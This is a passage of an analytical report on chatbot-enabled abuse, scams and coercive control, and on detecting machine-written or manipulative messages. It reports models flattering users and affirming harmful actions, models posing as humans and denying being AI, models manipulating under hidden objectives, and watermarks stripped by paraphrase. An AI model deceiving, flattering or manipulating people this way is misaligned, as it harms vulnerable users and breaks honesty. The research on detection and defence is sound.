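| Chatbot-normalising | Excuses or trivialises abuse | A chatbot agrees with a derogatory claim about women |

Abuse is chatbot-enabled when the sender uses a model to write to someone he wants to control. It may also be chatbot-normalising if the model echoes his contempt for her before helping with the message.

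McGlynn and colleagues argue that chatbot-enabled abuse is markedly more dangerous than older technology-enabled abuse, because the advice is so detailed and personal and comes with encouragement. They also think it moves users from curiosity to action faster. Both claims are plausible, and Dadig's case fits them, but nobody seems to have compared abusers who had a chatbot with similar abusers who didn't. Florence did most of his damage with hacked accounts and doctored pictures.

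Their own review shows how little evidence there is. They searched seven academic databases and ordinary search engines up to the end of January 2026. Of 2,345 potentially relevant studies, they kept 12, along with four reports from organisations such as UNESCO. Only five of the 12 studies were peer-reviewed. Six studied the same companion app, Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. The excluded studies covered topics such as general bias in AI, people who insult chatbots, and chatbots that support victims.

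Only one of the 12 studies explicitly described what it found as violence against women. McGlynn and colleagues call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers fail to see the harm because their categories have no place for it. They cite a study in which Collu and colleagues asked models how to create content to harass particular people online. The models gave specific guidance and also offered advice on surveillance, but the study did not mention gender. This may be partly because a computer scientist testing whether a model will help with harassment has some reason to define the request without reference to the victim's sex. But such tests tend to treat harassment as a single request, when the danger to a former partner comes from months of such requests.

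UNESCO's 2023 report, as McGlynn and colleagues describe it, identified ways to use chatbots to generate content for harassing women on a large scale and to get advice on stalking. Like Collu's study, it shows what models could be made to produce, but not how often abusers ask for it. The models of 2023 are also long out of date.

McGlynn and colleagues cite a United Nations study in which 23.8% of women in public life said they had experienced online violence assisted by AI. This is only a rough guide to the wider problem, since the figure presumably includes fake images, and public figures attract more abuse from strangers than most women do. McGlynn and colleagues spoke to organisations that work with victims, including Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. They did not interview victims because they had only five months and could not provide the support that such interviews require.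 They also cite the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a stalking support service, which has reported that every case brought to its helpline now has both an online and an offline element.

### Does the chatbot side with the abuser?

In the 7am episode, Griffiths discusses why ChatGPT "always sides with the abuser". An obvious objection is that a chatbot has only the user's account and supports whoever is typing, so it would also support a victim who asked.

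Research on sycophancy partly tests this reply. *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, by Diverting Hate, cites a 2026 study in which leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception, illegality or harm. The figure is relative, so if people approved of 40 actions in every 100, models would approve of about 60. People who give advice usually hear only one side too. If the people in the study judged the same accounts as the models, hearing only one side cannot explain the gap, and the models were more willing to approve.

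The reply is also weaker than it seems, because one side's account often shows that the sender should stop. If a man writes that his former girlfriend has told him three times not to contact her, that is enough for a model to decline to help him contact her again, even if everything else he says about her is true.

Diverting Hate, a non-profit that works against online radicalisation, tested three companion apps with 102 prompts across four scenarios. In one scenario, the user asked the chatbot to play "Jess", a woman who had turned him down. All three apps went along with it to some degree. CrushOn.AI, speaking as Jess, said that she had never stopped thinking about him. Kindroid first asked whether he had done something to put her off, but later called her decision a mistake. When asked whether Jess was wrong to reject him, Character.AI answered "maybe". Such replies are dangerous when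 the user is a man who already refuses to accept a woman's answer.

In another scenario, Character.AI and Kindroid both challenged the user's claim that women were incapable of loyalty. When he said that this conversation was the only place where nobody would call him a misogynist, both became more comforting. Diverting Hate interprets this as their resistance collapsing. That seems too harsh a reading of Character.AI's reply, which was that he wasn't a misogynist for feeling hurt. This is true, and a counsellor might well say it. The Jess scenario is stronger evidence, although companion apps are designed to play characters and a general assistant may behave differently. Even the smaller general models that Tan and colleagues tested refused or gave harmless answers to some of the manipulators' requests.

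Training for users' approval encourages sycophancy, and McGlynn and colleagues add that it inclines models to continue whatever story a user has begun. Users like the result. Court Watch reports that in August 2025 OpenAI moved everyone from GPT-4o, which it had acknowledged was too sycophantic, to GPT-5, but restored the old model almost at once because so many people objected. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in 2026. A company that makes its model less agreeable therefore risks annoying its customers, while the person who benefits may never have used the product.

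When a user complains about a partner, a chatbot would do better to ask about conduct, such as what the other person has asked for and what happens when someone says no, than to treat every complaint with suspicion. A victim's account is one-sided too, and she may have spent years with a man who tells her that she imagines things. A chatbot that questions her memory would be repeating the tactic. Questions about conduct don't require it to decide which partner is more truthful, and the answers are often more revealing than either partner's opinion of the other.

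### Victims' own use of models

Victims can use the same tools. McGlynn and colleagues note that many survivor organisations have been developing chatbots to support victims, though their review leaves these projects out to focus on abuse. A general chatbot can help a victim write a short, unemotional reply about when to collect the children, or read a long message for her and pick out the one practical question. A calm tone can protect her by giving the abuser less to react to, although the same tone can also disguise an abuser's anger.

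Models may be even more useful for keeping records. If the harm lies in a pattern, a dated list of two years of messages can show what no single message does. A model can do much of the sorting, which is tedious by hand and means rereading hundreds of painful texts. But it can also leave things out, soften the wording or get a date wrong, so the victim needs to keep the originals and check the list against them. She also has to think about who can open her account. Invading a partner's privacy is one of the controlling tactics that Gampe and colleagues describe, and an abuser who finds the conversation may learn that she is planning to leave.

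Sycophancy is also a risk when the victim uses the chatbot. A woman whose partner has taught her to blame herself may ask how to stop provoking him. A model that accepts her description will reinforce the abuser's claim that she is to blame, even though he has never used the chatbot. It will help her become more careful around him, when she needs to hear that his rages are not her fault.

Abusers can also present themselves as victims. A controlling husband can have a model compile a calm, dated list of his wife's failings that quotes her angriest messages and omits what he did beforehand. The list may look much like the record she has been keeping of him. A police officer or judge who receives both would need to read the full exchange of messages and ask what each partner feared would happen if they disobeyed the other.

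## Telling whether a machine wrote a message

Someone who receives a suspicious message, or a moderator at a dating app, may want to know whether a language model wrote it. Software can look for traces that models leave unintentionally or for a hidden mark that the developer added. Both methods need much more text than most private messages contain.

### Tests of how predictable the words are

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks a likely one. People choose unlikely words more often, and statistical detectors use this difference. A detector runs the message through its own language model and averages the probabilities of the message's tokens. If the average is above a threshold, it labels the message as machine-written.

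The log-likelihood test averages the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. The log-rank test uses each token's place in the model's list of likely candidates. A newer method called Binoculars compares how predictable the text is to two related models.

An average over a few tokens is unreliable because one unusual name can change the result for a ten-token message, though it hardly matters among 200 tokens. The random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the length, so it is about three times as large at 20 tokens as at 200.

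Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested the three methods on human text from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and on machine text from two open-weight models. They set a separate threshold for each passage length so that each detector would wrongly flag about 5% of human passages. The table shows the share of machine-written passages each detector caught at these thresholds.

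| Length in tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

Log-likelihood and log-rank were useless at 10 and 20 tokens, where they did no better than a program that flagged 5% of all passages at random. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 20-word chat message is about 25 tokens long. At that length, Binoculars would catch roughly one machine-written message in seven. With a threshold chosen for 200-token passages, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of the 10-token human passages. These figures are only a rough guide to private messages from current models, because the passages were not chats and the two open-weight models were small ones from 2024.

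Better detectors could improve on these results only up to a point. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an ideal detector built with exact knowledge of how often people and models produce each possible text. When either could have written a text, the detector can only pick the more likely source. If half of all texts come from machines, its lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between the distributions of human and machine texts. With an overlap of 80%, it would be wrong 40% of the time. The overlap is presumably large for short messages, since a person and a model can both write "Good morning, did you sleep well?"

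### Classifiers trained on examples

To build a classifier, developers collect many texts by people and by models, label them, and train a neural network to tell them apart. The network can learn to recognize habits of style that nobody specified. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions, for example, that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect.

The best commercial classifiers do very well on long texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human texts from a public benchmark or on a set of texts from recent models. With only 200 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

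Text that a person and a model wrote together is harder to identify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the same two products on essays written before ChatGPT's release. The products labeled few of the essays "AI", but both also have a "mixed" label, and false alarms rose when the researchers counted it as AI use. For GPTZero, false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident labels. Many of the messages in this report are mixed, such as a scam worker's rough draft that ChatGPT polished.

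Most detectors also have a recommended minimum text length. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools and universities, suggests at least 300 words.

### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to detect by marking it as the model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often wherever several words would do. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

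If half the vocabulary is green, about half the tokens in a human text will be green by chance. The test measures how far the actual count is above that:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and √T/2 is the typical size of chance variation in G. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as watermarked if z exceeds 4, which would happen by chance for about three human texts in 100,000.

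In one watermarking test, 200-token passages contained about 160 green tokens on average, or 80%. The number expected by chance is 100, with a typical variation of about 7.1, so the z-score is 60 ÷ 7.1, or about 8.5. A 20-word chat message of 25 tokens with the same share of green tokens would have 20. The number expected by chance is 12.5, with a typical variation of 2.5, so the z-score is only 7.5 ÷ 2.5, or 3.

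The test would flag the message as watermarked only if at least 23 of its 25 tokens were green. If each token in a watermarked message has an 80% chance of being green, the test would catch only about one such message in ten. Lowering the threshold to 20 green tokens would catch about 60% of them, but would also flag about one human message in 500. On an app that carried a million human messages a day, there would be about 2,000 false alarms daily.

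A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. In another example from the same paper, only a quarter of the vocabulary was green, and a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected by chance. But pushing the model harder towards green words can make its writing worse, and the model has little choice of words in the stock phrases of everyday chat.

Google has used a watermark in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic has used it in Claude since August 2026. It is based on a method called SynthID-Text and is designed not to affect the quality of the text. Anthropic explains that a model normally uses a random number to choose between equally suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead.

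Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports 75% detection at only 150 tokens, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That test used a different, smaller model and different texts, which may have allowed more choice of words and so made the watermark easier to detect. Outsiders can't yet measure how well the watermarks in Claude and Gemini work.

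Light editing usually leaves enough of a watermark to detect, but paraphrasing and translation do not. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it. The detector also reported a watermark in 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts that had none. A scam worker who runs a model's reply through a separate translation program may erase the watermark without meaning to. If Claude translates the reply, the translation will carry Claude's own watermark.

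The recipient of a message usually can't check it for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the organisations that may apply to use the company's detector, including regulators, police, news media and researchers. Even if one of them gets a negative result, the message could have come from another company's model, which would have a different key, or from an open-weight model whose operator left the watermark out.

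### People writing in a second language

Statistical detectors can mistake writing with a limited vocabulary for machine writing, because both are predictable. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, even though a machine had now helped write them.

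Those versions of the detectors are now out of date, but Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) found in *Style as a Confound* that some publicly available detectors still mistake non-native speakers' writing for machine text. They ran 13 detectors at their default settings on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, the widely used Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 88%. Log-rank flagged all of them, probably mainly because of its default threshold. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so some of the errors may be due to formal academic style rather than non-native English.

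After professional editors corrected the English in the same manuscripts, the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25% to 32%, while the share flagged by another classifier, MAGE, fell from 17% to 8%. Automatic paraphrasing has a larger effect. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors set to flag 1% of human documents, and one of them flagged 20% after paraphrasing. It is debatable whether all of these are errors, since a program had chosen many of the words.

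Detectors can avoid bias against second-language writers. Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native speakers. Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, but nearly all private messages are shorter than that. A woman who writes to her English boyfriend in her second language is therefore among the people whose messages a detector is most likely to mislabel as machine-written.

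### How well people can tell

People also have trouble telling AI writing from human writing. In a 2024 study cited by Scientific American, they correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a snippet of news about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

Models have also passed as human in conversation, even though a conversation offers more clues than a snippet. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 students and online workers. Each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona.

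Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The most accurate judges said something strange to see how the other side would react, or typed commands meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective methods. People who used chatbots often were not consistently better at spotting them.

These judges knew that one of the two was a machine, which a recipient normally doesn't know. Participants in the seven-day trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues didn't know it either, and 20 of the 22 identified the model partner only after the researchers told them that one partner was an AI. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which oddities that people had explained away later look like obvious signs. The task was also easier by then, because participants only had to compare two partners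 they had known for a week. Someone with a single online boyfriend has no second partner to compare him with, and may have no reason to try.

### Asking the model directly

Suspicious recipients can ask whether they are talking to an AI, but they cannot rely on the answer if the operator has told the model to pose as a person. Gressel and colleagues gave the persona from their experiment to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and asked each model five questions, 20 times each. In some, they asked whether it was a bot or an AI. In another, they wrote that deceiving people with AI was unethical and told the model to admit what it was. None of the 300 answers identified the sender as an AI.

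One participant in the experiment asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. After the reveal, she said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

The three models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. Gressel and colleagues suggest giving a suspicious conversation partner tasks that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tasks will stop working as models improve. They also don't work against the usual arrangement in scam compounds, where a worker copies replies from ChatGPT and can solve the puzzles himself.

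### The European Union's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires some disclosure of AI use. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that a later amendment postponed only certain duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

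A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the marking duty, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, from watermarking. The exemption makes sense because short texts carry little evidence, but it covers most chat messages. The law firm PLMJ adds that the code restricts watermark detection in ordinary text to specialists because detection is less reliable there.

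Senders have fewer duties than the companies that provide the models. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* explains that people generally have to disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public about certain matters of public interest. Even then, they don't have to disclose it if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. So this rule doesn't require a man to tell his wife that ChatGPT wrote the apology he sent her.

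The chatbot rule is more relevant to dating apps that present a model's characters as real people, at least if they operate in the EU. It is unlikely to deter criminal groups that already ignore laws against fraud and human trafficking.

### Innocent senders use models too

Even a perfect detector would reveal little about a sender's purpose. People commonly use AI for help with dating, and many also use it to translate or correct their messages. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry a watermark even if a company's staff wrote it and Claude only cleaned it up or translated it. An immigrant's letter to his landlord could also carry one if he had Claude translate it. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

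A moderator who removed every machine-written message would therefore block messages from the immigrant and the shy man as well as the scam worker, but would let through Brett Dadig's threats, which he seems to have made without ChatGPT's help.

Evidence that a model wrote a message is more useful when it contradicts something the sender has said. If a man says he wrote his long letters without any help and a reliable test finds a watermark in them, he has probably lied. He may have done so because he is running a scam or because he is embarrassed about his spelling.

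## Telling whether a message is manipulative

If a message's origin reveals little about its purpose, the alternative is to examine its content. Moderation filters already do this for threats, hate speech and some kinds of crime. Gressel and colleagues tested whether three such filters would also detect a romance-baiting scam.

### Three filters and a thousand dialogues

The filters were Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, which the companies offer to developers who build chatbots. The researchers could not ethically send real scam conversations to these services, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each of four types: tax scams, online-shopping scams, romance-baiting and ordinary chat. The tax scams were short and threatening. In the online-shopping scams, the scammer pretended to have paid too much and asked for the difference back. The romance-baiting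 dialogues ran for seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and ended before the scammer tried to extract money. Three experts on romance-baiting read 40% of those dialogues to check that they were realistic.

Each filter judged one turn at a time, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if any of its turns triggered the filter.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
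|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Gressel and colleagues report, as their headline result, that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues. The filters did flag some dialogues, but the researchers counted only flags raised for the right reason, and there were none. They inspected the flagged dialogues and found that harmless text had triggered every flag. For example, OpenAI's tool classed as harassment a message that included the words "I'm rooting for your awkwardness".

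The paper lists these mistakes as an "FPR" of 100%, but in this table FPR means the share of flags that were wrong. The figures for online-shopping scams confirm this reading, since Llama Guard flagged 189 of them and the paper's FPR of 2.65% is 5 out of 189. A false positive rate is normally the share of innocent items that a detector flags, which was at most 0.4% for the ordinary chats.

A moderator who opened the 47 dialogues flagged by OpenAI's tool would have found 47 scams, but the tool may have flagged them more because they were long than because anything in them was suspicious. Each dialogue had 210 to 350 turns, so a tool that wrongly flagged one turn in about 1,300 would flag nearly a fifth of the dialogues. It would flag about the same share of equally long chats between honest couples.

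OpenAI and Google built their tools mainly to catch toxic speech, not fraud. The tools missed every tax scam too, so their results don't show that romance-baiting is especially hard to detect. Llama Guard's results do show this, because it has categories for non-violent crime and privacy and caught nearly all the tax scams. Those categories cover a demand for immediate payment but not a question about how someone slept.

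Gressel and colleagues add that a person usually handles the final stage of the scam, so the company whose model wrote the friendly messages may never see a request for money. OpenAI's cases are a little more encouraging, because some of those scammers also used ChatGPT when demanding money.

The test gives little evidence of how well a general-purpose model could do if told what to look for. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to check that each romance-baiting dialogue contained the tactics they wanted, such as flattery, invented hardship and hints of wealth. This was an easy task because GPT-4.1 had also written the dialogues, but it suggests that a model can recognise the tactics when given a list of them.

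### Labelled examples of manipulation

To test whether a model can detect manipulation, researchers need examples that people have already labelled. An early collection was MentalManip, which researchers at Dartmouth College released in 2024. It contains about 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, with labels for whether one character manipulates another and how. Like private messages, the dialogues are exchanges between people, but screenwriters usually want the audience to notice the manipulation.

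Most of the later collections consist of chatbots' replies to their users. Researchers can use them to measure how well people and models recognise manipulative language, but the results may not apply to messages between two people with a shared history.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) contains 401 requests to a chatbot, each with a harmful reply, a safe one and an expert's explanation. It sorts the examples into seven kinds of harm, including psychological, emotional and economic harm. On a sample, the labellers' agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for a subjective task, but the labellers still disagreed on a fair number of cases.

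The researchers then asked six models to judge the harmful replies. On the main score, which weights accuracy by the kind of psychological tactic, the models ranged from 71.8 for Qwen-2.5-72B to 89.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the test included no harmless replies, it could not measure false alarms, and a model that called every reply unsafe would have appeared good at telling safe from unsafe.

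All six models did worst on "autonomy harm", one of the categories closest to manipulation. It covers deception or pressure that undermines a person's ability to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 44 of the 56 autonomy harm examples, compared with 51 of 56 for physical harm. The physical harm examples contained dangerous instructions, which are not manipulation in the sense used here.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges. They gave 13 models a hidden objective in 1,000 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a savings product, and had GPT-4o play the user for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people reading each one.

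After the researchers adjusted for how generously each person scored, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.459. They call this strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable. The correlation is certainly not due to chance, but a correlation of that size means that the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The human raters also differed from one another. Some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while most of the AI's totals fell between 20 and 40.

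The AI judge also had more to go on than the recipient of a message does, because it read the plans that the tested models wrote before each reply as well as the replies themselves. It was instructed to give at least one point to any planned strategy, however faint. It may still have mistaken fairness for manipulation. One of the most common strategies it found was "strategic sandbagging", in which a model acts neutral to hide the conclusion it prefers. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for this strategy went up.

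### Knowing what to look for

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how much it helps a detector to know which tactic to expect. They defined ten categories of hidden intention in chatbot replies, including emotional manipulation, false claims of authority, covert advertising and insecure code. They had two small models reply to 4,000 prompts, with a hidden intention in half of the replies. People checked a tenth of the labels and agreed strongly.

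Classifiers trained on these examples often failed when the same tactic appeared in a new context. They had learned the vocabulary of the training topics, so they missed manipulative messages about other subjects and flagged innocent replies that used similar words.

General-purpose models were better judges, especially when the researchers told them which category to look for. The table shows the average results for three of these models.

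| Judge | What it was told | Innocent replies flagged | Manipulative replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The one category to look for | 10% | 12% |
| | All ten categories | 29% | 9% |
| | No categories | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | The one category to look for | 11% | 18% |
| | All ten categories | 21% | 18% |
| | No categories | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | The one category to look for | 10% | 22% |
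| | All ten categories | 13% | 33% |
| | No categories | 3% | 52% |

When the judges had no category to look for, those that missed fewer manipulative replies mostly flagged more innocent ones. OpenAI's o3 rarely flagged an innocent reply but missed half of the manipulative ones. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the innocent replies. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative replies. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a reply could contain a tactic other than the one the researchers had put there.

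This test was easy in one respect, because each manipulative reply contained an overt tactic that the judges could see without reading earlier messages. Whether a private message is manipulative can depend entirely on what happened a month earlier. But a company checking its dating app for investment fraud knows roughly what it is looking for, so its position is closer to that of the better-informed judges.

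None of these labels measures harm. Shen and colleagues found that existing tools for detecting manipulation in text were poor at predicting how far people's beliefs had shifted. A detector can therefore agree with its human labellers and still flag the messages that affect people least.

### Software that looks for coercive control

Police have reason to want software that can find coercive control. According to the University of Warwick, abuse investigations now routinely involve months or years of messages across several apps. Victims in England and Wales have waited up to four and a half years for police to return their phones.

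The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, funded a feasibility study of software that would identify perpetrators from their messages. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify Perpetrators of Technology Facilitated Coercive Control* (De Montfort University, 2023) describes how researchers at four universities collected abusive messages from six court transcripts and from online repositories. For comparison, they used Twitter posts that showed no coercive or controlling behaviour. They trained three classifiers on the 1,012 messages and found them fast and accurate, although their summary gives no scores.

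Comparing abusive partners' messages with tweets makes even a high score hard to interpret. People write differently to a partner than to the public, so a classifier could do well by learning to tell private messages from tweets. A better test would compare abusive partners' messages with those of other couples, including couples who are quarrelling. Many messages, such as "Text me when you get home", would then appear in both groups.

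The researchers also surveyed 81 victims of domestic abuse, and 70% were willing to share their data with the police if AI was used. The victims and some of the 28 police staff in a second survey doubted that the software could understand messages in their wider context.

A much larger study, by Kim and Karystianis (2023) for BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, Australia, used police records instead of messages. They analysed officers' written accounts of 526,787 domestic violence events, using 618 rules they wrote to find 48 behaviours, such as threatening a pet or keeping someone from her friends. A rule might match a phrase like "refused to let him in the house" and its variants.

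In an earlier evaluation of the method on 100 police accounts, about 90% of the behaviours the software reported were in the text, and it found about 90% of the behaviours the text described. Across the full set, it found at least one behaviour in 57% of events. Most of these were property damage, threats and verbal abuse. Controlling behaviour, such as isolating a partner or taking her money, appeared in fewer than 1% of the accounts. It is presumably more common, but officers called to a violent incident may not see it or write it down.

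Kim and Karystianis then tested whether the extracted behaviours helped predict another violent domestic offence by the same person within 12 months. They used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5. A model that used age, criminal record and other standard information had an AUC of 0.83, and adding the extracted behaviours did not change it. A model that used only the behaviours had an AUC of 0.57.

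The study shows that software can extract behaviours correctly and still be no help in deciding who is in danger. This result doesn't mean that coercive control is harmless or unrelated to violence, because the software could find only what officers had recorded, and coercive control can do serious harm without any further assault. The data also covered violence between relatives and housemates, not just partners.

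### Why most alarms would be false

Scams are probably a small share of all conversations, so most of the conversations that even an accurate detector flags may be innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, and that a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 scams but also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent conversations, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags would be correct.

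Srivastav and colleagues give the general formula, which in words is:

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Even if the detector in the example caught every scam, only about 9% of its flags would be right, up from 8%. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag only about one innocent conversation in 1,100. The filter test included 250 ordinary chats, which is far too few to show whether any filter is that accurate.

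The judges in *Unknown Unknowns* were much less accurate. GPT-5.4, which was not given a category to look for, caught 73% of manipulative replies and flagged 10% of innocent ones. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be right. A low base rate makes flags less reliable even when the judge knows what to look for. When GPT-4.1 looked only for needless refusals, 82% of its flags were right in a test where half of the replies contained one. If only one reply in 20 contained one and the error rates stayed the same, about 19% of its flags would be right.

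A detector's flags are far more likely to be right where scams are common. Suppose a bank uses the same detector as in the example, but only on customers whose payments already look suspicious, and one in ten of them is being scammed. Out of 1,000 such customers, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the app does after it flags a message. If it shows the recipient a short reminder never to invest money on the advice of someone she hasn't met, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of her time, though people may start to ignore reminders that appear too often. If it closes the sender's account, it would punish about 11 innocent people for every scammer. A second check can remove many of the errors, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging harmless flirting.

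### Judging whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues propose that detectors should follow a conversation over time instead of judging each message separately. In a romance-baiting scam, intimacy grows unusually fast and the talk then turns to money. This sequence is recognisable even if no individual message is suspicious.

This approach could detect patterns that a message filter misses. One is the alternation of warmth and withdrawal that pick-up artists teach, which shows only across a sequence of messages. Another is a man still writing after a woman has told him three times to stop, even if his latest message is a polite question about her week. In an investment scam, a warning at the first mention of trading might still come in time to limit the loss, because the first deposit is often small.

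Coercive control would still be difficult to detect. A year of messages might show how often a man demands to know where his partner is and how quickly she apologises when she answers late, but it would not show him shouting at her in the kitchen. Detection may work better after a separation, when more of the abuse is in writing.

Some honest relationships follow the same pattern as a scam. A couple who meet online may declare their love within two weeks, and one may then lend the other money for a flight. When scams are rare, the most important measure of a detector is how often it wrongly flags such couples. To estimate this rate, researchers need complete private conversations from people who are not being scammed, but few couples are likely to donate them.

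Complete scam conversations are also hard to get, because they last for weeks and usually move from one app to another, so perhaps no single company holds the whole exchange. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that collects these conversations by using a language model to pose as a victim and keep scammers talking over long periods. This could supply many examples of how scammers write, but not of how real victims respond.

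*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used language models to reconstruct 11,573 conversations from 177,989 victims' reports on a public website run by the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. It then tested whether models could tell, turn by turn, when a scammer was about to ask for money or information. Classifiers trained on the reconstructed conversations did substantially better than general-purpose models. Even strong models were only moderately successful at predicting the scammer's next move.

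All the conversations in *PreScam* came from scam reports, so the test measures whether a model can tell when a scam is nearing its end, not whether a conversation is a scam. Victims wrote the reports afterwards, when they knew which details mattered. To compare how early the models gave a warning, the researchers allowed each a false-alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, a seven-day dialogue like those in the filter test could produce more than 20 premature warnings.

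The most promising results come from conversations that take place after a scam has begun. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) built a system that analyzes what customers tell their bank about a suspicious payment. They trained it first on reports from the same website and then on customer-service conversations. In one example, a customer says he paid a $500 electricity bill with gift cards because a caller threatened to cut off his power.

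On 1,115 real conversations, the system was 84% accurate at identifying which of six broad tactics the scammer had used. It was also much better than GPT-5.4 at identifying the particular type of scam. The bank starts with a suspicious payment, so it avoids much of the base-rate problem, and it doesn't need the scammer's messages. But the customer may already have lost the money. The method also depends on the customer being willing to talk, and scammers like those in the Poipet network tell their targets to keep everything secret.

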